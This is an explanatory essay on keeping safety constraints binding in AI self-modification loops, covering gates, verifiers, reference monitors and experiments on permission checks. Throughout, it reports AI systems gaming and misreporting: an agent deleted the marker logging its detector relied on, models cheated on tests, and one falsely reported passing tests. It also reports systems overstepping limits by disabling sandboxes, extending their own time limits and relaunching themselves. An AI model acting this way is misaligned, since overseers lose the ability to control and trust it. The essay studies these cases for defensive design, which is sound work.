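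Another way to avoid this problem is to reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can expect its successor's conclusions to be right 99.99% of the time without contradicting itself. But it gives up certainty, and small risks accumulate over generations. If each generation has an independent 0.01% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through 10,000 generations without one is only about 37%.

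### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues use probability to study "tiling". A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them, so they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. The agents they study follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

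Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. It assumes that the agent's utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how its code produces that behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it. Both are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't realistically plan every future choice in a single calculation, and an agent that could wouldn't need to trust its later self.

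Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that makes one choice at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first press. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it will choose red now, so it would benefit from modifying itself to always press green. One theorem assumes that such failures don't occur, which they admit amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

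Their main theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, but needn't know what they will be. The Löbian obstacle prevents this kind of trust in agents that rely on proofs. However, each self-modification may change only one choice and can't force any further modifications, which excludes nearly every change a coding agent makes to its scaffold. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, like a chess player who knows the exact value of the next move before finding it. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax this requirement. Any error in the agent's estimate then carries over to the conclusion without growing, so the agent would have to learn to reduce it to zero.

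The theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent might still change itself if it is indifferent. They also don't cover accidents like the one with the cached search tool. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches, and they consider the main open problem to be agents with limited computing power, which can't work out everything that follows from their beliefs.

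### Gates that classify changes

If a gate can't prove that a change is safe, it can estimate how likely the change is to be safe. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to improvement. It requires statistical evidence that each change improves the system, and it divides a fixed allowance for error among all the changes in a run. Like the two-gate rule, this gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

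Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a fixed allowance for safety errors soon brings improvement almost to a halt if the gate is a classifier. A classifier measures some features of a proposed change and judges from them whether it is safe. At step n, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal and aₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

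δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite

The first condition limits the total risk, however long the loop runs. If every safe change counts as an improvement, the second means that the loop never stops accepting improvements. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second.

The two are connected because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. If a gate accepts some range of feature values, it accepts both the safe and the unsafe changes in that range. It can choose a range where safe changes are far more common, but such ranges contain only a small share of all safe changes. A standard result called Hölder's inequality turns this into a limit:

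aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. Suppose each change gets a score that follows a bell curve, and the average safe change scores one standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one (a separation of 1). Then we can take C to be about 2.7 and β to be 2/3. To keep the total risk finite, the gate might let δₙ fall as 1/n². In that case, aₙ is at most 2.7/n^(4/3), and the sum of aₙ is less than 10 even over infinitely many steps.

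The impossibility theorem covers risks that fall at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. With certain slower schedules, a classifier could meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore also calculates the most a classifier can achieve in a fixed number of steps. The calculation below uses a million steps, a total risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1.

1. The best plan divides the budget equally, so the gate may accept one in a million unsafe proposals at each step.
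2. It must therefore set the passing score 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change.
3. The average safe change scores 1 standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one, so the passing score is still 3.75 above it. About 87 in a million safe changes score that high.
4. Over a million steps, the gate accepts about 87 improvements.

A sound verifier accepts a change only when it can prove the change is safe. If it could approve half of the safe changes, it would accept 500,000 improvements.

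### How far this result reaches

The limit can't apply to every gate that accepts or rejects changes, because a verifier does that too. Whether it applies depends on the information the gate uses. The theorem covers gates whose features leave safe and unsafe changes mixed together, while a verifier works by finding a region that contains no unsafe changes. Better evidence could therefore help a classifier too. The same formula gives very different results when the assumptions change.

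| Assumptions, over a million steps | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| Separation of 1, as in the example | 87 |
| Separation of 3 | about 40,000 |
| Separation of 5 | about 600,000 |
| Separation of 1, but only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe | about 18,000 |

The gate can increase the separation by running more tests. If each test has a separation of 1 and the errors are independent, averaging 25 tests gives a separation of 5. Accepting half of all safe changes would take 23 tests per change over a million steps, and only 36 over a billion. But averaging reduces only random error, so it doesn't help if a dangerous change looks harmless in every test.

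Scrivens's budget treats every proposal as unsafe. The last row of the table shows the effect of dropping that assumption. If only 1,000 of the million proposals are unsafe, the gate can accept one in a thousand of the unsafe ones and still expect to let through just one. If the share of unsafe proposals stays fixed, this changes the numbers but not the long-run limit. If the share falls fast enough as the proposer improves, the limit disappears, because even accepting everything would carry a finite total risk. The opposite could also happen if the proposer learned to make unsafe changes that look safe, which Scrivens doesn't test for.

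It is also unclear how much safe and unsafe changes overlap in practice. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations between them of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated robots. In another test, on a simulated robot steering around obstacles, one classifier accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained during the run, eventually rejected every change. But these changes were random adjustments to a controller's weights, so there was little reason for safe and unsafe ones to look different. Safe and unsafe code edits by a language model may be easier to tell apart. The theorem also assumes weights that can vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover edits to a scaffold, which is text.

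### What the verifier proves

Scrivens's verifier relies on a simple geometric argument. Suppose a robot follows a path that never comes closer than m to an obstacle, and a change of size 1 to its weights can shift the path by at most L. Any change smaller than

r = m / L

then shifts the path by less than m, so the robot still can't hit anything. For one controller with 240 weights, m was 0.326 and L about 44.6, so r was 0.0073. The verifier only has to measure the size of a change, which took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

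However, the figure of 500,000 improvements is misleading because every change approved this way is close to the original controller. The best controller Scrivens found within that distance performed only about 3% better. To go further, the system must adopt a new controller as its starting point and measure m and L again. In a test with a robot arm and obstacles, ten such moves reduced the safety margin from 0.046 to 0.001. In one of five repeats, the verifier accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. Scrivens had estimated L in this test rather than proving it, and an estimate that is too low makes the approved region too large.

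The demonstration on a language model was small. Scrivens used GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and changed only 147,456 weights added to it. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its level before the change. All 50 versions tested inside the approved region passed, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. L was again an estimate. With the values of L that Scrivens could prove, the region allowed only two to twelve training steps, depending on the model.

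The definition of "safe" is a bigger problem than the scale. A model could still predict text well after it starts helping people write malicious software. Scrivens came closer to testing this with the larger model Qwen2.5-7B, where a safe version had to respond acceptably to ten adversarial prompts. None of the 42 full checks in that run failed. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 failed, and the final model was unsafe by that standard. Scrivens concludes that the method works with any definition of safety, but the two runs also show how much a guarantee can depend on the definition.

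### Cheaper proofs

AI systems can now produce very difficult machine-checked proofs. In 2026, Anthropic announced a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) predicts that if the cost of proof falls nearly to zero, certifying the software in aircraft and medical devices could take weeks instead of years.

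Proofs that take less work to produce could also help self-modification loops, at least for ordinary code. For the cached search tool, the property to prove might be "whenever the tool returns text from a folder, the agent has permission to read that folder at that moment". A proof would cover every possible sequence of searches and permission changes, while the test suggested earlier covers only one. But somebody has to think of the property first. Nobody knows how to turn a requirement like "doesn't help with malicious software" into a statement about a language model's weights that a checker could handle.

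Even for ordinary code, it's easy to prove too little. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how an AI system translated the compression program zlib into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it.

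*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes two bugs that a programmer found by testing a verified version of zlib with many unusual inputs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct.

AI systems can also help decide what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that write both specifications and proofs. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems about three real code bases and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. In a self-modification loop, however, a proposer that wrote its own specification could choose one that was easy to satisfy. People can use specifications that an AI suggests, but the one the gate enforces has to be in the protected part.

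The proof checker needs protection too, and it can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A loop that rewarded accepted proofs would favour any candidate that exploited such a bug, which would be a form of objective hacking. Programmers have written several independent checkers for Lean proofs, and a gate that required more than one of them to accept a proof would be harder to fool.

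## Why is it not enough to write the constraints down?

A proof or a test can show that a candidate breaks a rule, but this only helps if the loop then blocks that candidate from running. Documented constraints, which exist only in places such as a prompt or a company policy, have no mechanism to block it. That may be good enough in a single conversation, since current models follow most of their instructions. It is much riskier in a self-modification loop, which gives a model many chances to drop a rule and then keeps the versions that score best.

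### The argument from selection

The case for binding constraints has five steps.

1. A loop keeps the candidates that score well and pass its gate.
2. If neither the score nor the gate depends on a rule, a candidate that drops the rule does just as well as one that keeps it.
3. If the rule makes tasks slower or harder, a candidate that drops it does better.
4. Each edit is another chance to drop the rule, and nothing in the loop puts it back.
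5. Over many edits, the rule therefore survives only by luck, or because the model doing the editing goes on respecting it.

Suppose following a rule doesn't hurt the system's performance, and each accepted edit has a 1% chance of deleting the rule by accident. The chance that the rule survives 80 accepted edits is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. After 300 edits it is about 5%.

A rule that lowers the score disappears faster. Suppose 1% of versions ignore such a rule and leave twice as many descendants per generation as the others. After seven generations, versions that ignore the rule make up 56% of the newest versions, and after ten, 91%.

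Zelikman and colleagues saw written limits fail in two ways in the Self-Taught Optimizer. The program that improves other programs had limits on how often it could call the language model and the scoring function. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce these limits, most early programs stayed within them, but the programs that exceeded them performed better, so the loop came to select those. Revised versions also often left out the written limits altogether, for the sake of "simplification".

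Some written rules may survive the loop without enforcement. "Run the tests before you finish", for example, will probably raise a coding agent's score, so the loop has a reason to keep it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes selection that ignores constraints as a possible cause of drift, but it doesn't claim that safety and usefulness always conflict. Still, people usually write a safety rule to forbid something that would otherwise be convenient, and a loop is likely to lose those rules.

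A person who approves every edit can enforce a written rule by rejecting edits that break it. A fully autonomous loop lacks this safeguard. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites SEAgent, which teaches itself to operate a computer through its screen. Its rate of unsafe behaviour on one benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3% as it learned. According to the survey, it is an open question whether any loop can stay safe over many rounds without human input.

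### What a written rule can achieve

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own scaffold and archives the working versions, gave a clear example of a written rule failing. When its context grew very long, its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed results without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run to see whether the system could fix this problem itself.

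The researchers first needed a way to detect invented tool use. The agent's code added special markers to the log each time a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. On each of three tasks, an agent earned one point if it invented no tool use, and a second if the model also used real tools in every call. The agent had instructions not to change the markers.

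In 150 rounds, the best honest agent averaged 1.67 points. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers. The model could still invent tool use, but the detector no longer had any markers to find. This is objective hacking. A direct instruction forbade the edit, but the score rewarded it, and only the score affected which versions the loop favoured.

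The edit looks innocent and may have been only a cleanup. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format. The loop would have given the edit the same score whatever its purpose.

Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detector's code from the agent, a precaution that didn't depend on obedience. This helped, because objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see that code. But the detector relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. A gate that made each candidate run a real tool and then checked for the marker would have rejected this candidate. The example comes from a single run with a model from 2024, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

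Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write 10,000 improvements to a program that was supposed to run code in a sandbox. GPT-4 switched the sandbox off in 0.42% of them when it was given no written warning and in 0.46% when it was given one. The rates for GPT-3.5 were 0.12% without the warning and 0.17% with it. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no sign that the warning helped.

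Newer models follow such warnings more closely, though not uniformly. *CheatBench* (2026) tests whether agents cheat on ten kinds of task, from mathematics to chess, and whether a short reminder in the prompt stops them. A higher score in the table means more cheating.

| Reminder in the prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
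| Told to do its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Told not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

The wording of a constraint also matters a great deal. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. When a prompt ordered them in capital letters not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest prompt cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On a version built from SWE-bench tasks, however, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under strict wording and 66% under looser wording.

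These results can support an objection to the argument from selection. "Don't cheat" is too vague for a gate to enforce, yet it changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour across very different tasks. A model with good values can recognise violations that a test would miss because nobody anticipated them. If training makes those values reliable enough, a list of fixed rules might add little.

Even a small remaining rate of cheating matters in a loop, though. If a model cheated on 2.8% of its edits, independently each time, the chance of at least one such edit in 80 would be about 90%. The real rate is probably lower, because *CheatBench* includes many temptations to cheat that routine edits lack. But if cheating raises the score, the loop will tend to keep the rare edit in which the model cheats and build on it.

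Trained values also depend on things the loop may change. For example, the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it could read its own notes. In their paper on teachability, Wang and colleagues describe safety training and written constitutions as learning or control signals, and warn that an agent may stop generalising from corrections if there is no limit on how far its self-edits reshape what it can learn. Good values are still worth having because they reduce the number of bad proposals, but they can't determine what the loop does with the bad proposals that remain.

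### Limits within the system's reach

Even an enforced limit is weak if the system can edit it. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system of the same name that designs machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results as a paper. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one case it changed the limit from two hours to four. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in.

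The time limit worked until the system edited it, since that is how the experiments came to hit it. The trouble was its location in code that the AI Scientist was free to rewrite. The Darwin Gödel Machine's time limit belongs to the sandbox around the agent, so an agent that edits its own files leaves the limit unchanged. *The AI Scientist* itself recommends strict sandboxing, with restricted internet access and limits on storage. (One run had filled nearly a terabyte by saving a copy of a model after every training step.)

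Even a limit placed out of the system's reach may not hold. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that a capable system would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. If its software environment stopped it from changing its own code, it might alter that environment or persuade an operator to change the code. He expected an arms race between restrictions and ways around them.

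Crude versions of this have already happened. At least one program in the Self-Taught Optimizer tried to create a new connection to the language model with a larger allowance. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. Dharna and colleagues, who report that case, also describe a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues on self-copying programs. The researchers tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over.

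Selection was enough for those simple programs to escape without wanting to, because the rule covered only what they did during the test. A self-modification loop could produce the same result if a gate tested candidates under conditions that differ noticeably from ordinary use.

This is a serious objection to relying on a gate alone, but it doesn't favour written rules, since a system that can defeat a sandbox can also ignore a written rule. Omohundro was equally doubtful about restraints inside the system. He argued that a system with a "revulsion" at changing its own machine code could still build an improved copy of itself or give the work to an outside helper. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* disputes his premise that capable systems will naturally try to improve themselves. That may be right, but it offers little reassurance here, because the designers of a self-modification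 loop have already set the system to improve itself.

### An experiment with permission checks

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on enforcement. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.) The experiment resembles the example of the cached search tool, which became faster by checking permissions less often.

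The experiment uses small programs that act on other people's behalf. They do four kinds of job: reading data during a login session, writing files inside a permitted folder, using a tool within the limits of an approval, and acting with a simulated user's consent. Each program receives a stream of requests, mixed with events such as someone withdrawing permission. A separate log records every action, so a program can't hide an unauthorised one. Programs must also complete the permitted work, so they can't earn full marks by refusing everything.

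In each round, a language model proposes two new versions of the program. In most runs, its job is to make the program use fewer resources. Asking the user for consent uses 12 units and carrying out the action uses 1, so the obvious way to save is to ask less often. This is legitimate as long as an earlier consent still applies. The prompt includes the complete safety rules and an instruction to preserve them.

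For the first three rounds of one comparison, the gate ran only 12 of its 24 tests. The written rules covered everything, but the gate enforced only some of them. By the third round, the consent programs had become 70.6% cheaper on average, and only 11 of 72 took no unauthorised action. Over the whole comparison, a safe program gave way to an unsafe one 61 times, and 60 of those changes made the program cheaper. This is what the argument from selection predicts. When the gate ran all 24 tests from the start, no run ended with an unsafe program. (The full tests also gave the models more feedback, which may explain part of the difference.)

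The editing models in that comparison were Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder. A similar comparison included a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose runs never selected an unsafe program in 792 rounds, even though the gate was just as incomplete at first. So written rules can be sufficient for a while if the model is good enough.

The danger also depends on whether breaking a rule saves anything. In a related experiment by Zhang and colleagues on customer-service dialogues, the models edited an agent's notes and which parts of the earlier conversation it could see. Unauthorised actions were no more frequent after six rounds than at the start.

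### When every candidate fails

In the original comparison, the gate ran all 24 tests from round 4 onward and detected the unsafe programs. But 48 of the 72 consent runs were still using an unsafe program at the end of round 12.

The cause was the rule for what happens after a rejection. Many loops follow the formula given earlier, which keeps the incumbent whenever the gate accepts nothing new. This is sensible when the incumbent is sound, but if the incumbent and both proposals fail the tests, the formula still returns the incumbent, and the loop keeps running a program that the gate has rejected.

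In one run, a program from round 3 compared a consent's expiry time with a version number, without checking that the consent was still current. This cut its routine cost from 1,584 units to 396. The program took 15 unauthorised actions on the 24 test streams that the loop never used for selection. The gate rejected every candidate from round 4 onwards, so the same program was still running in round 12.

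To isolate this effect, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases, a model's first two proposals both failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left unsafe code running, while returning to the original, correct program restored safety. The proposals and test results were identical in both conditions, so the difference came entirely from what the loop did after rejecting the proposals.

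Better models make this situation rarer. In the follow-up that included GPT-5.6 Sol, a rejected and unsafe incumbent kept running in 346 rounds, all but one of them in runs with Qwen3 Coder. But even a good model may need several attempts at a repair, and some version of the code has to run in the meantime.

Which version of the program a model edits can also matter. The three weaker models had six rounds to fix the 42 failed programs. When they kept editing the current version, 14 programs remained unsafe, compared with one when they edited the original. The two stronger models fixed nearly all of them either way.

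Enforcement didn't prevent useful improvement. Across all four kinds of job, the 288 runs that had the full tests from the start produced correct programs that cost 43.4% less to operate. The runs with the incomplete gate saved 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 produced a correct program, and some of their savings came from skipping necessary checks. These figures leave out the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only briefly.

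### When a stored score goes out of date

A program can also become unsafe without anybody editing it. Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories with the complete gate in place from the beginning, then introduced a new kind of permission after four rounds. In one version, one party's permission depended on another's. Suppose Alice grants Bob access to a file and Bob passes it on to an agent. If Alice withdraws Bob's access, the agent's access should end too, but the agent's access token doesn't change. A program that rechecks permission only when the token changes will therefore keep treating the agent's access as valid. In the other version, a resource could move to a higher security class without any change to the token.

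This affected 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All the original programs also stayed correct, because they asked for permission every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record under the old rules but produced the most unsafe programs under the new ones. Its shortcut was valid when the model wrote it, so neither better values nor a complete set of tests at that time would have prevented the problem.

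All the loops then received the new rules and tests. Loops that edited and retested the incumbent soon repaired the unsafe programs. In each round, loops with an archive selected which program to edit and which to run. Each selection could use either the score stored when a program was first tested or its result on the current tests. The table shows what happened over the next six rounds.

| How the loop chose the program to edit | How it chose the program to run | Histories ending unsafe, of 72 | Histories ending fully correct, of 72 | Rounds with an unsafe program running, of 432 |
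|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | Stored scores | 22 | 32 | 132 |
| Current tests | Stored scores | 22 | 32 | 132 |
| Stored scores | Current tests | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Retesting only the program chosen for editing did not make the program that ran any safer. An unsafe program still ran in all six rounds of the same 22 histories, and in 123 of those 132 cases a new proposal that passed the current tests was already available. Retesting the program chosen to run solved the problem on these tests, even in rounds when the loop was editing an unsafe parent, but it took about 23% more testing.

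The same thing happened with real search software. Zhang and colleagues connected their tasks to OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and to the functions that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to pick parents and update its archive. They introduced the new permissions after eight rounds. In 22 of 48 histories, all edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, the software kept using stored scores to select an unsafe program up to round 100, even though the archive contained a correct alternative each time.

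In one history, a program from round 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero on the current tests. The loop kept choosing it, even though the archive also held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. When the researchers updated the stored scores, the loop switched to the round 13 program before the model had written any new code. Choosing by current results gave a program that was correct on the main tests in all 48 histories.

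This happened with more than one model. When the policy engine was Casbin, which is a real one, half of the 24 histories ended unsafe, and those failures came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result doesn't show a fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine as its designers used it, because their benchmark never changed and they had no need to update old scores. Zhang and colleagues, not the designers, added the rule for choosing what to run. The risk arises when someone uses such an archive for work in which the rules can change.

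A fallback needs retesting for the same reason. For each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues took the latest program that had passed all the old tests and ran it under the new rules. It was unsafe in 20 histories and wrong in some other way in 15, so an engineer who fell back on it would often have restored a faulty program. If no stored version passes the current tests, the remaining safe choice is to pause until one does.

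A test in the gate therefore doesn't make a constraint binding unless its result controls what runs. That includes stopping the incumbent when it fails the test and repeating the test when the rules change. This assumes that the rules and tests are right, as the experiment did. The experiment's editing models also never rewrote themselves.

### Enforcing the wrong rule

A gate enforces its tests exactly as they are, including any mistakes. A person or a language model can often tell what a badly worded instruction was meant to achieve, so a mistake in a gate's tests may do more harm than the same mistake in a written instruction.

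A gate may also reject too much. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that safeguards on agents' updates halved the share of harmful updates that got through, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of improvements that the agents missed from zero to 16.5%. The checks that decided on each update agreed with later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. With evidence that weak, a stricter gate mostly trades accepted harmful updates for missed improvements.

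The more dangerous gap is a rule that nobody thought to write. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It succeeded partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists knew not to do this, but the rule seemed so obvious that nobody had told the system. They feared the reactor would eventually break and asked the researchers not to use the controller again.

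The researchers removed those coils from the set the network could control and retrained it, and it kept the plasma stable without the strain. This was more reliable than adding a penalty for strain and hoping the network would learn to avoid it, but it was possible only because somebody had noticed the problem and could say exactly which coils to remove. The permission study has a similar gap. On new combinations of events, three of the 48 histories with updated scores still ended with an unsafe program, because the main tests didn't include those combinations.

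Enforcement suits rules that people can state precisely and check easily, such as a time limit or a permission. A requirement like "don't deceive the user" is much harder to turn into a test, and a poor test might reward better concealment. Such rules have to depend mainly on trained values and human review, and the argument from selection is a reason to keep checking whether these still work.

### Why the documents still matter

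Designers can't write a test for a rule that nobody has stated, so most binding constraints start as documents. The people responsible for a system also need to be able to explain what it was supposed to do and who approved a change, and a gate that only accepts or rejects changes doesn't provide that information.

Records can also expose failures that the gate missed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps the chain of edits behind each agent, so people can trace a perfect score to the edit that removed the markers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that a series of such records can show whether small changes are adding up to drift.

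The stored scores in the permission study were accurate records of old tests, but they became dangerous when the loop used them as permission to run a program under new rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which version of the rules each test used, so that the loop can detect outdated results and repeat those tests before running the program again.

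## How can constraints be built into the loop?

A constraint holds in a self-modification loop only if the loop cannot run a version of the code without checking it and the system cannot change the check. Computer security experts worked on a similar problem in the early 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and any of them might write a program to take it over. The requirements they set still apply, and one self-modifying system from October 2026 follows them fairly closely. Its gate worked as its designer intended, but its tests were wrong several times, and no gate can correct for wrong tests.

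### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share a computer. The study assumes that the attacker already has an account and can run programs, so controlling who can log in isn't enough. Its main idea is the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to do so, and blocks the attempt if not.

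Anderson sets three requirements for such a mechanism:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs every time.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply these requirements to current AI agents and conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of them. The model reads the rules as text alongside its other input, which can override them. Nothing makes the model check the rules before acting, and nobody can test every way it might respond.

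File permissions can largely meet the first requirement in a self-modification loop. The operating system should block the proposer from writing to the gate. It should also protect everything the gate depends on, such as its settings and the software libraries it loads, because changing any of those can change the gate's verdict.

The second requirement is harder to meet, because changes can take effect in several ways. An agent might patch itself while running, write a new tool halfway through a task, or save a note that later versions read as an instruction. A gate that inspects only finished edits to the code would miss all of these. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent's own notes alone made it refuse far fewer harmful requests. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a security layer underneath AI agents, adds that the checks are incomplete if an agent keeps any other route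 to the same models, tools or files, such as a forgotten password in a settings file.

Exceptions are risky too. Anderson points out that if some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other requirements themselves. Suppose a gate saves time by not checking edits that change only comments. The routine that recognises such edits is now part of the gate, and a mistake in it could let any edit through.

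Anderson's example for the third requirement is a Honeywell operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. The evaluator in a modern loop may well be larger. To test a coding agent, it has to install and run entire software projects, and some evaluators use a language model as a judge.

Designers can partly avoid this problem by separating enforcement from evaluation. A short program can compare the files, run the evaluator and start only a version that has passed. People can check that program thoroughly, even if they can't do the same for the evaluator. The design can then ensure that the loop starts only versions the evaluator has passed, though the evaluator may still pass a version it should have rejected.

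### One edit through the gate

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI agent for research problems whose answers a program can check. In six days, the agent worked on fourteen problems for about $180 in model fees and beat four published results in quantum information. Ganesan, an independent researcher working alone, ran each problem in only a few sessions and made no controlled comparisons, so the paper is more useful as a guide to building such a system than as evidence of how well the design works in general.

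Ganesan calls the protected part the kernel and the editable part the genome. The genome contains the prompts, the tools, the procedure for proposing edits, and a "playbook" of lessons from earlier runs. The kernel contains the scoring programs, hidden tests, archive, gate and budget. Anything the system might have a good reason to change goes in the genome, unless changing it would let the system alter its own grade.

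Agents work in sandboxes that don't contain the kernel's code, the hidden tests or any passwords. The kernel also keeps its own record of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's reports. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector for invented tool use lacked this protection.

Each edit to the genome has to pass four checks.

1. **Files.** The edit may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. Every kernel file must stay identical, down to the last byte.
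2. **Performance.** The kernel tests the candidate on two sets of programming tasks, one of which it holds out from the process of developing edits. Scores run from 0 to 1, and neither set's score may fall more than 0.03 below the incumbent's.
3. **Cost.** The candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent.
4. **Suspicious gains.** If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it. A jump that large may well be a mistake or a case of objective hacking.

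When an editing agent proposes a change, it must also state its evidence, the suspected cause of the problem, and which tasks the edit should improve. The kernel compares the predicted improvements with the results. If an agent's predictions keep failing, the kernel selects it less often to propose edits.

Only one edit that the system wrote for itself has gone through this gate. It added four lessons from 16 earlier runs to the playbook. One was to list the methods previous runs had tried and pick a different one. Another was to test certain ideas for about a minute before spending a lot of computing time on them.

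The edit changed only the playbook, which is in the genome. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the held-out set. But the lessons led the agent to run more experiments, and the cost roughly doubled, from the incumbent's $2.72 to $5.50, so the gate rejected the edit.

Ganesan notes that the gain could be due to chance, because each task ran only once, and that a person might reasonably have accepted the extra cost. All the system's discoveries came from the original genome, so there is no evidence yet that the Infinity Machine can improve itself. There is also little evidence about its gate, which has made only one decision about a self-written edit, and that edit was harmless.

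The same figures show a weakness in the rule for human review. The incumbent already scored 0.927 on one set of tasks and 1.000 on the other, so no edit could have gained more than 0.073, and even an edit that faked a perfect score would not have triggered a review. A better rule might use the share of remaining failures that an edit removes, which can be large even when the score is high.

The cost limit has a different problem, because it compares each candidate only with the version before it. Five accepted edits that each raised the cost by half would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. Small losses in performance could build up in the same way. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well would prevent this.

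### When the protected tests are wrong

The scoring programs caused more trouble than the gate. No agent edited them, since they were in the kernel, but agents exploited faults in them four times. These agents were working on research problems rather than editing the genome, but the cases are still relevant because a gate also depends on scoring programs.

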